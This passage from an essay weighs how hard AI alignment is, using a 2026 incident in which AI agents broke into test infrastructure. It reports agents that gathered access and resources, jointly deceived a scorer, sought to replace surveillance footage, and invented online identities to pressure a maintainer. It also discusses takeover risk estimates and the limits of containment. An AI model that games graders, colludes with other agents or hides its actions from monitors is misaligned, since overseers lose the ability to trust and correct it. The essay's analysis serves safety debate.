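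The July attack only partly fits Hubinger's account. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents collected access and resources over several days, which is a step toward what he worries about. But their goal was to pass a test, and they discussed their plans openly in text that a monitor could have read. By his criterion, a fault that developers could have found by reading the transcripts belongs to the easier part of the problem, and the attack doesn't show how hard the rest is.

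His warning in September was also about the future. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. In Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he says he considers the risk from present models low. He fears superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, and he says this self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected.

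### People whose minds changed

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices, had expected a simpler case, in which a few agents had broken out separately and wanted the answers to their tasks. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says that the agents' obsession with the scorer and their detailed thinking about it surprised even her. She compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it.

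Cotra's reaction shows why the details of an incident can matter more than its occurrence. Many people expected an agent to cheat by breaking into something, but far fewer expected hundreds of agents, each supposed to work alone, to run joint projects to deceive a scorer, with some giving up their own chances in order to help. If alignment is easy, those details may have been much less likely than a simple break-in. In that case, Cotra had good reason to change her beliefs more than someone who had read only the headline. She later wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months before, the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

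But Cotra wasn't arguing that alignment is impossible. She called concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motives. Her remedy is a new science of producing models that aren't motivated to cheat, with minimum standards for every company. That remedy can work only if people can change a model's motives.

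Paul Christiano's change of mind is probably the most striking. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he heads the Alignment Research Center. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September, when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit to work on safety, he said there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term.

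*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He found the previous three to six months extremely alarming, and said they looked roughly like what people might expect to see shortly before something really bad.

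Christiano's reasons concern both the motives of AI systems and the speed of progress. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he used the British government's test, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer, as an example of an AI learning to pursue a high score when it should be helping people. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days after the lectures, he says that if companies don't slow down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. A break-in is evidence about motives, but much of his alarm comes from how soon he thinks very powerful systems could arrive.

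He also thinks that no current approach by itself has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That estimate is bleak, but it isn't close to zero. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. The true figure would be lower if their failures were related, which they may well be. He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, and he hopes that AI systems will work out the rest.

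*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief dated 21 September from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is more cautious. It calls the attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way that people could lose control of AI, but gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also notes that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will stay in control of more capable ones, since greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it does. In terms of the example, people would probably have stopped the July agents whether alignment was easy or hard, so the fact that they did is little evidence for either.

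### Researchers who thought present methods would suffice

Before the attack, some researchers had become more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. In January, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

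One of their reasons was that models learn a great deal about human values from human writing. In 2019, researchers hadn't known how to teach models about those values. Another reason was that new models had improved gradually enough for developers to correct mistakes between versions. Jan Leike, who then led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January that models that lied and cheated after heavy reinforcement learning had made him nervous in early 2025. By the end of that year, newer models were doing much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. He concluded that simple interventions are very effective.

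Leike's optimism was limited, which makes it easier to reconcile with the attack. He said that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what models produced, and that aligning superintelligence was unsolved. He thinks people need only build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. The attack makes such trust look harder to establish, at least for models trained like OpenAI's, but it did not involve an AI doing alignment research.

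Garriga-Alonso made a bolder case in the comments under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He argued that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He also proposed that each aligned model could help align the next, slightly smarter one. Hubinger replied that the gap between successive models may keep growing, which would make each step harder. Another commenter objected that whether the gap grows depends on how people measure capability, since the same progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on another.

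Even if every step is equally hard, each one has to be very reliable. Ten steps in a row succeed about 60% of the time if each has a 95% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. Hubinger's main fear is that a misaligned model helping to build its successor would pass its own goals on to that successor, so the error would carry over into later models and developers might never see it.

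The attack supports some of Garriga-Alonso's argument. People survived a serious failure and learned from it, and the agents' reasoning was readable, as he had predicted it would be when a model misbehaved. But he had also argued that it would take an enormous amount of selection in training to push a model away from the decent habits it learned from human writing. OpenAI's training evidently applied enough selection to produce a model whose agents usually joined a break-in once they knew about it. This is only one model, but it should make him less confident that ordinary commercial training is gentle enough to preserve those habits.

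How far someone like Dalrymple should move depends on how much more likely they think the attack was in worlds where AI causes extinction than in worlds where it doesn't. If it was three times as likely, an estimate of 6.5% would rise to about 17%, still far below the 40–50% Dalrymple started with. These statements by optimists all date from before the attack, so they reflect only the earlier evidence.

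### Deciding without a proof

People don't need to believe that alignment is impossible to support a pause or strict limits on AI. If the chance of a catastrophe is serious and waiting would reduce it enough, waiting can be worth the cost. Suppose that the person in the example, now at 13%, 60% and 27%, makes the following guesses about the chance of a catastrophe from building superintelligence:

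| Decision | If alignment is easy | If it is hard but solvable | If it is impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1% | 30% | 90% | 42% |
| Build after much more research | 1% | 5% | 90% | 27% |
| Never build | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Waiting cuts the overall risk from 42% to 27%, entirely because alignment might be hard but solvable. So a pause to do research appeals most to people who think the research can succeed. For someone who gave only a 3% chance that alignment is impossible, as in the last row of the earlier table of changes, waiting would cut the risk from 26% to 7%.

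To change the decision, a proof of impossibility would have to show that no method can make the risk acceptable. The risk would then be 90% whether companies built superintelligence now or in fifty years. The sensible policy would be never to build such systems, and to spend the money on enforcing a ban and on narrower AI, as Yampolskiy already recommends. A proof that nobody can guarantee perfect safety would not change the 5% in the table.

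The table leaves out the benefits that a safe superintelligence could bring, which people would lose by never building one. If alignment is solvable, a permanent ban gives up those benefits unnecessarily. Someone who thinks there is a 27% chance that alignment is impossible might therefore want a long pause that ends only if researchers can show that the problem is solvable.

The proposals that gained support after the attack are based on concerns about risk and time. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano on AI companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now". He wants the pause to last until the companies can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and companies that saw their models going wrong would no longer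 be able to slow down.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten reports that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter addresses a coordination problem in which each company thinks stopping alone would achieve little because its competitors would carry on.

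Even the strictest plan in the same post, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Plan S for "stop", allows for the possibility that alignment succeeds. Countries would agree to halt the growth of AI capabilities while people worked on alignment without help from more powerful AI, and they might build superintelligence in the distant future or never. Under the group's Plan A, countries would continue AI development slowly, use AI for alignment research, and reach superintelligence within a decade or two. If alignment were proved impossible, the alignment research in both plans would have no purpose.

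Difficulty on Olah's scale doesn't determine the risk by itself. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees with Hubinger's confidence about that end of the scale, arguing that people will probably fail even there unless governments and developers take the danger of extinction more seriously. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the July investigators, also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Transformer reports his estimate that international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

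If he is right, telling people that alignment is impossible could do harm. Researchers might leave the field and funders spend their money elsewhere. Garriga-Alonso left because he held the opposite belief, that the problem was nearly solved, which shows that beliefs about difficulty affect what people work on. A company that meant to build superintelligence anyway might also give up on shaping its models' motives and rely on containment, which Cotra expects to fail as agents improve.

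Shlegeris also worried that people concerned about misalignment would claim too much about what the attack demonstrated and "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Suppose that campaigners persuade a government to restrict AI by arguing that the break-ins prove alignment impossible, and that a company then releases a model that never breaks in during a year of tests. The government might conclude that the danger has passed, even though a more capable version of the model could still be unsafe. A restriction adopted because of a 10% risk of catastrophe would be easier to defend, since one well-behaved model wouldn't rule out that risk.
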